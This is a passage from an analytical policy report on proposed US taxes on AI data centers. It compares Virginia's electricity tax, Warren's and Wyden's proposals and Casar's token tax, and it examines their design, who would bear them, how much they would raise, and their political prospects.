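Warren may want a narrower tax. Her office's summary above the op-ed on her website describes a tax on the energy use of "data centers powering AI". An electricity meter doesn't measure AI use separately from other computing, so a tax on AI alone would need another way to identify it. The government could look at the type of chip, but the chips that run AI models are also used for scientific simulations and film effects. It could ask operators to report what share of their electricity goes to AI. But a cloud company often doesn't know what its customers are running, and one that does would have an incentive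 to understate the share. At Virginia's rate, relabeling a tenth of the electricity at a 100-megawatt site as non-AI would save nearly $1 million a year.

The tax must therefore either cover a lot of computing that has nothing to do with AI or depend on records few auditors could check. Virginia chose to tax nearly all the computing, which is easier to enforce.

Some Nordic countries tax data centers through their general electricity taxes rather than a special tax. Sweden and Norway ended reduced rates for data centers, and Donnellan reports that Finland was moving data centers to its general rate in July 2026. The United States has no general federal tax on electricity, so Congress would have to single out data centers or create a tax that also covered homes and factories.

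### Owners, operators and tenants

One company may own a data center, a second may run it, and others may rent space inside. Virginia's law treats anyone who "owns, operates, or occupies" the building as an operator. If several companies qualify, the one responsible for the utility account owes the tax on electricity from the grid. The law also requires the utility to list the tax separately on the bill.

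This rule is practical because the utility already knows who holds the account and how much electricity the account used. But the landlord often owes tax on electricity used by its tenants' computers. Whether the landlord can recover the money depends on the lease. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) advises companies to check whether their contracts assign the tax to the right party, and Donnellan adds that landlords may need separate meters to divide the tax among tenants.

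Whether a data center's landlord or its tenants pay the tax makes no difference to the government under a flat rate, but it would matter a great deal under a rate that rises with size. A landlord with ten small tenants could be treated as one very large user, while a trillion-dollar company that rented space from ten landlords might not appear in the tax records at all. A graduated federal tax would therefore have to identify the companies using the computers, not just the holder of the utility account.

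### Power from the operator's own generators

Virginia taxes electricity that a data center generates for itself at the same rate as electricity from the grid. The law also covers a separate power plant that supplies the data center over a private line. Without these rules, a 500-megawatt site could avoid $48 million a year in tax by disconnecting from the utility, in addition to any savings on grid charges.

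The company responsible for the generators must file a monthly return and pay the Commission directly. It also reports its electricity use every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which checks the figures with the Commission. Both agencies still start with what the company reports. A federal law could require sealed meters on generators or checks of reported output against the company's fuel purchases.

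Warren's op-ed uses the word "energy", and taxing energy could have a different effect from taxing electricity. A data center with its own gas turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 2.5 units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity it generates. A tax on fuel energy would charge that data center 2.5 times as much as one with the same computers and a grid connection, unless the law also counted fuel burned at the utility's power plants. Taxing the electricity each data center uses would avoid this difference.

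### A rate that rises with size

Warren's op-ed could also mean a graduated tax, with higher rates for larger sites. In a hypothetical version, Congress would exempt the first 100 megawatts of a site's average load, then charge $5 per megawatt-hour on the next 200 megawatts and $15 per megawatt-hour on everything above that.

A site that draws 500 megawatts all year would pay no tax on the first 100 megawatts. The next 200 megawatts amount to 1.752 million megawatt-hours over the year and would add $8.8 million in tax. The last 200 amount to the same number of megawatt-hours but are taxed at the higher rate, adding $26.3 million. The total would be about $35 million, or an average of $8 per megawatt-hour. The table compares this rate scale with Virginia's rate, ignoring Virginia's refunds.

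| Site running at full power all year | Flat tax at Virginia's rate | Invented graduated tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $9.6 million | $0 |
| 300 megawatts | $28.9 million | $8.8 million |
| 500 megawatts | $48.2 million | $35.0 million |
| 1,000 megawatts | $96.4 million | $100.7 million |
| 4,500 megawatts | $433.6 million | $560.6 million |

The graduated tax is lower for sites below 875 megawatts and higher for sites above that. A project the size of Meta's in Louisiana would pay more, and a local company with one small building would pay less.

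A tax with an exempt amount would also reward companies for splitting a large data center into smaller sites. Five separate 100-megawatt sites use as much electricity as one 500-megawatt site, but each falls within the exempt amount, so together they would owe nothing. Under Virginia's flat rate, they would owe the same $48.2 million as the single large site.

Companies might be able to get this benefit without moving any computers, by paying a lawyer to register the five buildings on a campus as five data centers with five owners. Many would do that to save $35 million a year, but few would redesign a campus for it. If the Louisiana project's cost of about $11 million per megawatt is typical, a 500-megawatt site costs over $5 billion to build, and the yearly saving is less than 1% of that.

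The obvious remedy is to apply the rates to the total electricity used at all sites under common ownership. The five sites would then owe $35 million. Congress would still have to decide how to treat joint ventures and rented computing. If the electricity used by rented computers didn't count toward a company's total, the company could stay below the threshold by renting from five unrelated providers.

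The exemption would apply to a company's sites combined, so a very large company would gain little from it. For a company using 5,000 megawatts, it would cover only 2% of the electricity.

The tax owed also depends on whether the law applies the rate scale to a site's average load over the year or to its load in each hour. A 500-megawatt site that runs at full power for half the year and shuts down for the rest would count as 250 megawatts under the yearly method and owe $6.6 million. Under the hourly method it would owe $17.5 million, because it would be in the top bracket whenever it ran. The hourly method comes closer to charging for the strain a large site puts on the grid, but it requires hourly meter readings from every site.

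### What the government would need to know

Virginia could start its tax the day after the governor signed the law partly because the state already taxed electricity use. The law uses the existing rules for collection, audits and appeals. The federal government would have to build a similar system with about 3,000 utilities and decide what to do about companies that produce their own power.

A flat tax would require a list of data centers above the threshold, the name of the company responsible for each, and the amount of electricity each one bought or generated. A graduated tax would also require records that connect sites with a common owner, and possibly the amount of computing each tenant used. A tax on gross receipts would not require the electricity figures.

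The government doesn't have such a list. Salinas's office expects a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to raise $1.76 billion, which implies that the country's data centers use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If Virginia reaches its cap, the state would account for almost a third of that total. Virginia's budget estimate may be too high, or the national figure may be too low. Without better data, Congress could misjudge how much a tax would raise by hundreds of millions of dollars.

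The mandatory survey that Warren and Hawley asked for could fill part of this gap. The Energy Information Administration began with three pilot surveys covering Texas, Washington state, and the area around northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. According to Warren's office, the pilots were voluntary, and a company could take part by reporting on just one of its data centers. The companies most worried about a tax could therefore decline to answer. The agency planned to finish the pilots by 30 September 2026 and then carry out a mandatory survey.

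First, the agency has to publish the proposed questions and take public comments. It has good reason to follow that procedure carefully, because cryptocurrency miners sued in early 2024 after it used emergency powers to require them to report their electricity use. The agency dropped that survey within weeks and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

Congress could use a complete survey to work out how much a given rate would raise and how many sites a 100-megawatt exemption would leave out, but to collect the tax, the authorities would still need a return for each site and a way to check it. Virginia is gathering some of the same information. Its General Assembly ordered the State Corporation Commission to collect data centers' electricity contracts and loads from every utility each year and report the totals to the legislature's budget committees. These figures could help show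 whether the tax's slow start came from late payments or from a forecast that was too high.

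## Taxing revenue or computing instead of electricity

On 6 August 2026, ten weeks after Warren's op-ed, two other Democrats proposed their own taxes on AI. Senator Ron Wyden would tax data centers' revenue, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would tax the data that AI models process. Both taxes would depend on numbers that are harder to check than an electricity meter reading.

### Wyden's tax on revenue

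Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax law. His plan first appeared in a white paper by the committee's Democratic staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. Data center operators would pay a tax on their gross receipts, with no deduction for wages, electricity or equipment. The staff describe the rate only as "low single-digit". At 3%, an operator that took in $220 million in a year would owe $6.6 million, even if it lost money.

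Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), does not mention a tax rate. Critics have used 3% and 4% in their examples.

The operator is normally the company that runs the data center and can sell its services, whether or not it owns the building. An AI company that rents computing from a cloud provider would not get a tax bill, just as it wouldn't under an electricity tax.

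The definition of a data center is about as broad as the one in Salinas's bill, so the staff propose exempting internet infrastructure and small local operators that don't sell to a hyperscaler. They would also exempt a company's own IT department if it is small, serves the company's workforce, and belongs to a business that doesn't sell AI or cloud computing. A hospital could then keep patient records on its own computers without owing the tax. If it moved the records to Amazon's cloud, Amazon would owe tax on the fees the hospital paid.

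In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object that the white paper defines neither "internet infrastructure" nor a "small" operator. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supports the tax, also wants a definition of "small". It suggests covering data centers of 20 megawatts or more, far above the 1-megawatt threshold in Virginia's law and Salinas's bill. It also proposes that small operators register with the Internal Revenue Service to prevent hyperscalers from misusing the exemption.

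For all but the largest companies, the tax would fall by the share of a data center's assets, at their original cost, that went into service before 2024. The cutoff is 2024 because Wyden's staff date the construction boom to the end of 2023. If $1 million of the assets dated from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the tax would be 20% lower. The reduction would shrink as operators replaced old servers. Public Citizen worries that a company could expand an old site to keep its early date, but the added equipment would count as new under this formula.

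Wyden would also tax data centers in space when they serve US customers. SpaceX and Blue Origin have proposed building millions of them, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). If an owner claimed that its orbital data center was a foreign asset, a withholding tax would apply to what US customers paid to use it.

The plan is much vaguer about foreign data centers on the ground, which the staff say merit "further consideration". As it stands, a company could avoid the tax more easily by using a data center in Canada than one in orbit. Lautz and colleagues warn that this gap could drive investment overseas, but Wyden's staff suggest that barriers other than tax may keep many data centers in the United States.

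### Companies that use their own computers

When Meta runs an AI service in its own data center, nobody buys the computing, so there is no sale to tax. Without a further rule, companies that do this could owe the least, even though they are the ones Wyden most wants to tax.

His solution is to estimate a minimum for what such a data center would have earned. The tax authority would take part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, add the year's spending on items such as rent, wages and electricity, and then add a profit markup that reflects returns in the technology industry. The company would owe tax on this figure or on its actual receipts, whichever was larger. The white paper gives no formula, but a simple version would be

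tax = *t* × the larger of *G* and (1 + *m*) × (*aK* + *E*)

where *t* is the tax rate, *G* is actual receipts, *m* is the markup, *K* is the original cost of the buildings and equipment, *a* is the share of that cost counted each year, and *E* is the year's running costs.

Suppose a data center cost $5 billion to build and costs $300 million a year to run. If the law counts a fifth of the construction cost each year plus the running cost, the total is $1.3 billion, and a 20% markup brings it to $1.56 billion. At a 3% rate, the company owes $46.8 million even if it records no sales. If it rents the computing to other companies for $2 billion, it owes $60 million.

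The tax depends heavily on how much of the original cost the law counts each year. If the law counted a tenth instead of a fifth, the tax on a data center with no sales would fall to $28.8 million. Companies would have good reason to lobby as hard over that fraction and the markup as over the tax rate.

Only large companies would face this test. The white paper's example thresholds are $25 billion in data center assets for an operator and $2 billion a year in spending on data center services for a customer. Meta's Louisiana project alone, at $50 billion, would cost twice the operator threshold. Once an operator passed $25 billion, the rule would cover every data center it owned, leased or ran. It would also cover any data center where a customer above the spending threshold used more than half of the services, and any site a large company controlled through loans or guarantees without owning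 it.

A customer could try to stay just under half at each of several data centers. It would gain less than a company would by splitting up a site under a graduated electricity tax, because the operators would still owe tax on what the customer actually paid them.

### Revenue without profit

The most common criticism is that companies owe a tax on revenue whether or not they can afford it. *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax* (Michel 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, models a data center that cost $1 billion, takes in $220 million a year and makes $33 million in profit before tax. A 3% tax on its revenue would take a fifth of that profit. The data center's total taxes would rise from 24% of profit to 44% in Charlotte, North Carolina, and from 80% to 100% in Santa Clara County, California.

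Lautz and colleagues make the same point with the example of a 4% tax on revenue. It would take 40% of the profit of a company with a 10% profit margin, and 200% of the profit of one with a 2% margin. The least profitable operators would pay the largest share of their profit, although Wyden's staff say they want to reach the companies most able to pay.

Michel's figures are probably somewhat too high. Businesses can normally deduct an excise tax from their taxable income, which at the 21% corporate rate would cut the cost of a $6.6 million tax to about $5.2 million, or 16% of profit. He also assumes the operator's revenue stays the same, so he leaves out any tax it could recover by raising prices.

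The criticism applies to Warren's tax too. If Michel's data center cost as much per megawatt as Meta's Louisiana project, it would draw about 90 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would owe $7.9 million under an electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, whether or not it made a profit. Michel and the Tax Foundation's analysts would rather tax profits.

### Ending tax breaks for data centers

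Wyden would also deny several tax breaks to new data centers. The best known is 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. Without it, the company would spread the same deductions over several years, so the government would collect more tax at first and less later.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a similar bill in July. It would end bonus depreciation for data centers that devote at least 20% of their use to AI, with an exception for buildings that earn a high environmental rating. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy. But it would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 and lose $1.1 billion in 2036, so Congress could not count on the money for a permanent program such as universal health care.

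Opportunity zones are mostly low-income areas where investors get a break on capital gains tax. An investor who sells shares at a profit can put the gain into a fund for such an area, postpone the tax on it, and owe no tax on the investment's growth if they hold it for ten years. Wyden would bar these funds from investing in new data centers, because his staff think the buildings bring few long-term jobs to poor communities.

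His plan would also affect real estate investment trusts (REITs), which own property, pass most of their income on to shareholders, and generally pay no corporate tax on the income they pass on. Rent from new data centers would no longer qualify for this treatment. The immediate cost would fall on landlords, not on hyperscalers that own their buildings.

In October, Wyden added research and development tax credits to the list. These credits let a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. Public Citizen had suggested in August that the committee look at them.

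The real estate industry disputes that these are special favors. In Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026), the Real Estate Roundtable, a trade group, calls the August changes "discriminatory tax penalties" because they exclude data centers from rules that apply broadly to other investments. That is a fair description of ending bonus depreciation, because factories could still deduct the cost of their machines immediately and data centers could not.

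But a general rule can still be unnecessary for a booming industry. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centers, predicts companies will build them "without all the subsidies". His prediction covers state and local subsidies as well as federal ones, so it doesn't show how much bonus depreciation matters.

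Some Republicans also object to tax breaks for data centers. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wants a federal tax equal to 100% of any state or local tax incentive for a data center (Staver, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). His bill covers large AI data centers and counts state sales tax exemptions for servers and chips as incentives, according to the Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*. The largest AI sites would then gain nothing from Virginia's exemption, and the savings would go to the US Treasury unless Virginia ended the exemption and collected the tax itself.

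### Casar's tax on tokens

Leddy reports that Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would tax tokens, the fragments of text or other data that AI models process. The tax rate would be linked to the national unemployment rate, and the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration and for jobs in fields such as child care, health care and housing construction. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, has called for a similar tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships, according to Roll Call.

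The link to unemployment reflects Casar's concern about job losses, but unemployment also rises in recessions that AI didn't cause. If the tax rate rose with unemployment in such a recession, companies would owe more per token while their customers were cutting back.

A token tax solves one problem with taxing electricity, because it doesn't apply to computing used for bank records or video streaming. It could also apply directly to an AI company that rents all its computing. Many AI companies already charge business customers by the token, so they have records of how many tokens they process.

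But a token, unlike a kilowatt-hour, is not a standard unit, because each developer decides how its models divide up text. If one model splits a report into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,250, the developer with the shorter tokens owes 25% more tax for processing the same report. Developers could reduce their tax by making tokens longer, without processing any less text. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would "identify one token".

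The law would also have to say which tokens to tax. Some models generate many tokens working through a problem before they answer, and the user may never see most of them. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers has no supplier to report its use, so the government would have to rely on the company's logs.

Tokens also vary greatly in price. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 5% to the price of a large model that costs $10 per million, and 500% to the price of a small one that costs 10 cents. The large model would then cost about 18 times as much as the small one, down from 100 times. Customers would have less reason to use a small model for simple work, even though small models generally need much less electricity per token.

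The Tax Foundation sees a precedent for a token tax in the "bit tax", a 1990s idea for taxing data sent over the internet. It would have charged more for a home video than for a contract worth millions of dollars, because the video contains more data. A token tax would likewise charge more for a long, useless answer than for a short, valuable one.

### How the three taxes compare

| | Electricity tax | Gross receipts tax | Token tax |
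|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Power a data center uses | Money it takes in, or an estimate | Data that AI models process |
| A likely way to avoid it | Underreport on-site generation | Underprice sales to related companies | Make tokens longer |
| Reward for using less power | Large | Small or none | None |
| Link to strain on the grid | Closest | Weak | Weak |
| Covers computing other than AI | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No |

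An electricity tax gives operators the strongest reason to save power. If Michel's data center did the same work for the same price with 20% less electricity, it would owe $6.3 million under a 1-cent electricity tax instead of $7.9 million. It would still owe $6.6 million under a 3% revenue tax, and the amount it owed under a tax on tokens wouldn't change either.

The rule for companies that use their own computing would give them little reward for saving electricity. In the $5 billion example, cutting the power bill by $50 million would lower the estimated receipts by $60 million and the tax by $1.8 million. If power cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same saving would lower a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour by $10 million. The rule could also discourage efficiency, because a company that bought more expensive chips to save power would raise its equipment costs and therefore its estimated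 receipts.

TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) calls Virginia's electricity tax a "reasonable proxy" for the costs that critics attribute to data centers. Electricity use is a rough proxy, but the alternatives are worse. A tax on revenue could charge two data centers the same amount even if one used far more electricity. A tax on the tokens customers use would miss a site that trains AI models at full power for months without serving customers. Wyden's tax would apply in full to a data center in orbit that takes no power from any grid.

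A tax on revenue is better for sharing AI's gains than a tax on electricity, because revenue can grow even when electricity use doesn't. Public Citizen wants to combine the two by adding an energy tax to Wyden's tax on receipts. Some of the money would reduce power bills for low- and moderate-income households.

Public Citizen also suggests adjusting the energy tax for an operator that lowers residential electricity rates by at least 1%. This adjustment would be hard to administer because several data centers could claim credit for the same reduction.

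### Prospects after the midterms

Warren is a sponsor of the worker aid bill that Wyden announced alongside his tax in October, as are Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Michael Bennet of Colorado. The bill would expand unemployment insurance and support workers who retrain after losing their jobs to AI. Wyden presents the data center tax as a way to fund help for workers, but he is its only backer named in the announcement. Warren appears not to have taken a public position on the tax. Her op-ed contains no obvious reason for her to oppose it, since she wanted Congress to consider larger taxes on AI as well as her own.

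Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will hold 54 Senate seats, and Wyden will become chairman of the Finance Committee in January, according to OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). A tax could pass the Senate with a simple majority under the budget rules, but President Donald Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need at least 13 Republican senators. They had won 253 House seats by 5 November, with 27 races undecided, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda* (2026). An override there takes 290 votes, so they would need Republican support even if they won all 27 undecided races.

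A data center tax also competes with other Democratic priorities. A week after the election, Wyden said the party would move first to reverse cuts to Medicaid and restore health insurance subsidies, and he suggested paying for this with higher taxes on the very rich. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that ten more years of the subsidies would cost $350 billion, about twenty times what Salinas's 1-cent electricity tax would raise over the same period at current consumption.

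Democrats haven't agreed on an approach to AI. When Wyden released his plan in August, there were already roughly half a dozen competing ones, according to NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt construction of new AI data centers, which would leave fewer data centers to tax.

Public opinion is more favorable. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers in November and supported some restriction or ban in all but one. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big tech companies.

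So far, Congress has come closest to agreement on electricity rates. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would make states consider standards for who pays data centers' electricity costs (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Senate Democrats blocked it, and Schumer called it "toothless".

Colgren (2026), in *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, expects the new Congress to be more likely to pass narrow bipartisan tax measures than sweeping ones. Limits on data center tax breaks may have the best chance, since Warner, Wyden and Moreno all want some version of them. Even these would be hard to pass, because Republicans made bonus depreciation permanent only in 2025 and Moreno's bill would not change it.

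A federal electricity tax is unlikely to become law while Trump is president. Salinas's bill is the closest to Warren's proposal, but it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and Salinas would then have to reintroduce it.

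## Who would bear the tax and who would get the money

A federal tax at Virginia's rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 1% to the cost of owning and running an AI data center. That is probably too little to drive much of the industry abroad. The revenue, about $25 a year for each US household at data centers' current electricity use, would also be far too little to pay for the programs Warren names.

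### What the tax adds to the cost of AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, models a typical AI data center with 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment. Owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the servers and buildings spread over their working lives. The equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use, so the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $591 million, or 7% of the yearly cost. Servers account for 60%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

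| Tax per kilowatt-hour | Tax on this site each year | Increase in its total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 cents | $78 million | 0.9% |
| 5 cents | $355 million | 4.2% |
| 10 cents | $709 million | 8.3% |

Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that makes AI servers, expects power to matter more at sites with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. It puts the annual electricity bill for 1,000 megawatts at $1.3 billion and the hardware's loss in value at six times that, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Electricity would be about 14% of the two costs combined. But Virginia's tax depends on how much electricity a site uses, not its price, so it would still add only about 1%.

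The tax would raise costs by a larger percentage at data centers with cheaper computers. If the servers in Epoch AI's example cost a quarter as much and used the same power, the tax would add 1.7% to the site's costs. A company that stores hospital records on ordinary servers could therefore see its costs rise by a larger percentage than one that trains AI models on the most expensive chips, which is the opposite of what Warren wants.

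### Shareholders, customers and landowners

Tax incidence means who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends the payment to the government. An operator that owes $78 million can accept a lower profit, raise its prices, offer less for land or build fewer data centers. Those with the fewest alternatives bear the largest share of the tax.

Economists measure this with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers offer more. For a small tax in a competitive market, customers bear

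share = *S*/(*S* + *D*)

where *S* is the elasticity of supply and *D* is the elasticity of demand. Suppose *D* is 0.7. In the first year or two, operators can do little about the data centers they have already built, so *S* might be 0.1. Customers would then bear about 13% of the tax, or $10 million of the $78 million, and shareholders most of the rest. Over ten years, investors can put their money into something else. If *S* rises to 3, customers bear 81%, or $63 million.

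A shortage of computing would keep the burden on shareholders for longer. If a lack of chips or grid connections limits how much computing operators can sell, they are probably already charging as much as customers will pay, so raising prices to recover the tax would leave machines idle. But customers whose contracts let the operator pass on new taxes would pay the tax from its first day until their contracts ended.

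Even if customers paid the whole tax, few would notice. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription would rise by about 18 cents if computing accounted for its entire price. Much of the cost would reach people indirectly, through insurers, banks and shops that use AI. Gordon and Patel make this point about a token tax, and it applies equally to a tax on electricity.

Land is different because its owner can't move it. A field with a grid connection in northern Virginia is valuable because data center developers compete for it. If the tax lowers what they expect to earn there, they will offer the landowner less. Electricians and builders can look for other work, though that is harder in a small town where one canceled project would have employed most of them.

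The communities that host data centers could lose the most per person if the tax stopped projects. Loudoun County in Virginia got 38% of its revenue from data centers in 2025, and it expected over $1.3 billion in 2026 from its property tax on their equipment alone, according to The Center Square's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*. The county has roughly 440,000 residents, so that is almost $3,000 per resident, which no national payment from an electricity tax could replace.

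### How much electricity use would fall

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to a long-term model of energy and the economy. When they varied the elasticity of demand from 0.2 to 1.2, AI's electricity use in the United States stayed within 5% of their main scenario. They conclude that price-based policies would have limited influence.

That conclusion is probably right for a small tax, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Kim and colleagues based their elasticities on research about internet services and Bitcoin because AI has too short a history. They also didn't put a tax in the model, and changing how strongly customers react to prices makes little difference if prices hardly change. A more direct calculation applies their elasticities to the 0.9% increase in cost. If operators passed on the whole tax, customers would cut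 their use of AI by 0.2% to 1.1%.

A different model gives a much larger response. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, study the Texas electricity market and assume that hyperscalers are less sensitive to price than other users. Data centers' demand in their model is

demand = *X* × ((150 − *P*)/120)²

where *X* is the amount they would use at $30 per megawatt-hour and *P* is the price they pay. With a tax of $11 per megawatt-hour, which is Virginia's rate, and no new power plants, their equations imply that data centers would use 16% less electricity. The wholesale price would fall from $30 to about $29. Power plant owners would bear a small part of the tax, and other customers would get wholesale power for about 3% less.

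A fall of 16% is hard to believe when the tax adds only 1% to an operator's costs. Crosier and colleagues chose their demand curve to illustrate how a market might behave and did not estimate it from companies' decisions. Companies' own statements also suggest a weaker response. Bisnow's *'Grow At All Costs'* describes a KPMG survey in which more than half of hyperscale tenants and data center developers said they would pay up to 50% more for electricity. Virginia's tax adds 13% to the price in Epoch AI's model. Companies may not act as they told the survey they would, but their answers and electricity's small share of costs together suggest that a tax of about a cent would do little to relieve the grid.

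### Moving abroad or slowing down

Senator Mike Rounds warned that taxed AI development would go elsewhere. He also told Roll Call that it might "not move as fast" as in other countries. Warren would need to answer both objections to support her claim that America would stay competitive.

A federal tax of about a cent looks small next to the tax differences that already exist within the United States. The $1 billion data center in Michel's example would pay about $18 million a year more in total taxes in Santa Clara County, California, than in Charlotte, North Carolina. A tax at Virginia's rate would cost such a site between $2 million and $9 million, depending mainly on how much of the $1 billion was spent on servers. Yet data centers provide about 13% of the city of Santa Clara's general fund, partly through a tax on the city utility's revenue, according to Data Center Frontier's *Powering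 Prosperity*.

Henrico County, Virginia, raised its tax on data center computers in 2025 from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value, according to AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*. On equipment assessed at $1 billion, that is an extra $22 million a year. Epoch AI's example site would pay about $2 million in federal electricity tax for each $1 billion it cost to build. Taxes may still affect where companies build. Santa Clara is in the middle of Silicon Valley, and some companies may have avoided it because of its taxes. But a company that accepts tax differences this large between counties is unlikely to leave the country over a smaller difference.

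A federal tax would be the same in every state, so data centers could avoid it only by moving abroad. Independent Women warns that they would move to "lower tax locations", but companies would still have many reasons to build near American customers, engineers and lenders. American data centers used nearly 40% of the electricity consumed by data centers worldwide in 2025, according to McCarthy, a reporter at Canary Media. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes a 2025 list of AI supercomputers in which the United States had 75% of the computing power.

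Power is scarce in other countries too. Data centers already use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The head of Britain's National Grid has suggested that its network may need an overhaul to accommodate them. The Persian Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* notes that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment in AI. China, the country Rounds named, is an unlikely destination because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to it.

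Rounds has a better case over the longer term. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, notes in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that companies can shift many AI tasks to another place when prices change. ITIF sees this as a way to relieve the grid, but it would also let a company with sites in Virginia and Canada move some of its training work to Canada. The company would need spare computers there, which few companies have during a shortage. If the shortage ends, a tax that other countries don't charge will matter more.

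The tax could also slow AI down without moving it elsewhere, by taking money that companies would have spent on new data centers. At Virginia's rate, it would cost them about $3.3 billion in 2026. Lautz and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few US hyperscalers will invest $581 billion that year, although not all of it will go into data centers. Even if the whole tax came out of that investment, the companies would lose about two days' worth. The money may still be hard to replace, because Epoch AI expected the investment of five large technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would take about $30 billion, or 5% of the investment, and Rounds's warning would be reasonable.

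Lincicome of the Cato Institute also predicts that business will go overseas, according to Leddy. But Lincicome is writing about policies that "block data centers", and a tax equal to 1% of costs would block very few of them.

### Leaving the grid to avoid the tax

Moving off the grid could be a more realistic way to avoid the tax than moving abroad. A third of planned US data centers would produce their own power, mostly from gas, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview described in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Developers are doing this mainly because grid connections take so long. The International Energy Agency found that many of these projects are still at an early stage, according to Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges*.

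A tax that covered only grid electricity would give companies another reason to generate their own. A gas plant that cost $3,000 per kilowatt to build and ran all year would need to earn about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, before fuel costs, to return 10% a year on the investment. Avoiding a tax of 1.1 cents would cover almost a third of that. Few companies could respond quickly, because the wait for new gas turbines is five to seven years, according to Crosier and colleagues. But a company that had already ordered turbines would avoid the tax without changing its plans.

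The government could lose a lot of money if it taxed only grid electricity and data centers turned to private generators. Forecasts suggest that US data centers will use 457 billion kilowatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024. If private generators supplied a third of that growth, a grid-only tax at Virginia's rate would miss about $1.7 billion in 2030. Other customers might still gain if fewer data centers competed for power on the grid, though the new private plants would compete with utilities for turbines and gas. Taxing private generation at the same rate, as Virginia does, avoids giving data centers a tax reason to choose one source over the other.

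### Treating industries alike

Many tax experts would object to the tax even if no data center moved. They want taxes to be neutral, so that businesses in similar circumstances pay the same whatever they produce. They also oppose taxing business inputs, the things a business buys to make what it sells. *State Taxation of Data Centers*, a Tax Foundation study (Walczak 2025), uses this principle to defend sales tax exemptions for servers. The principle would also apply to electricity, since it is also an input.

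Taxing only data centers' electricity can shift power to buyers who value it less. Suppose a data center would pay up to 9 cents for a kilowatt-hour and an aluminum smelter would pay up to 8.5 cents. Without the tax, the data center outbids the smelter. With a tax of 1.1 cents, the data center can offer only 7.9 cents, so the smelter gets the power. The economy loses half a cent of value, and the government collects nothing on that kilowatt-hour.

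Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* also warns that taxes can pile up as goods pass from one business to another. This is a bigger problem for Wyden's tax on receipts, which could apply more than once if one operator bought services from another. An electricity tax applies only once to each kilowatt-hour, but markups can still increase the amount passed on to the customer. If three businesses in a row each add a 10% markup to their costs, $1 of tax adds $1.33 to the final price.

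Lautz and colleagues would rather tax profits. They add that inventors usually capture only a small share of a new technology's benefits, so a tax on AI could leave its users worse off too.

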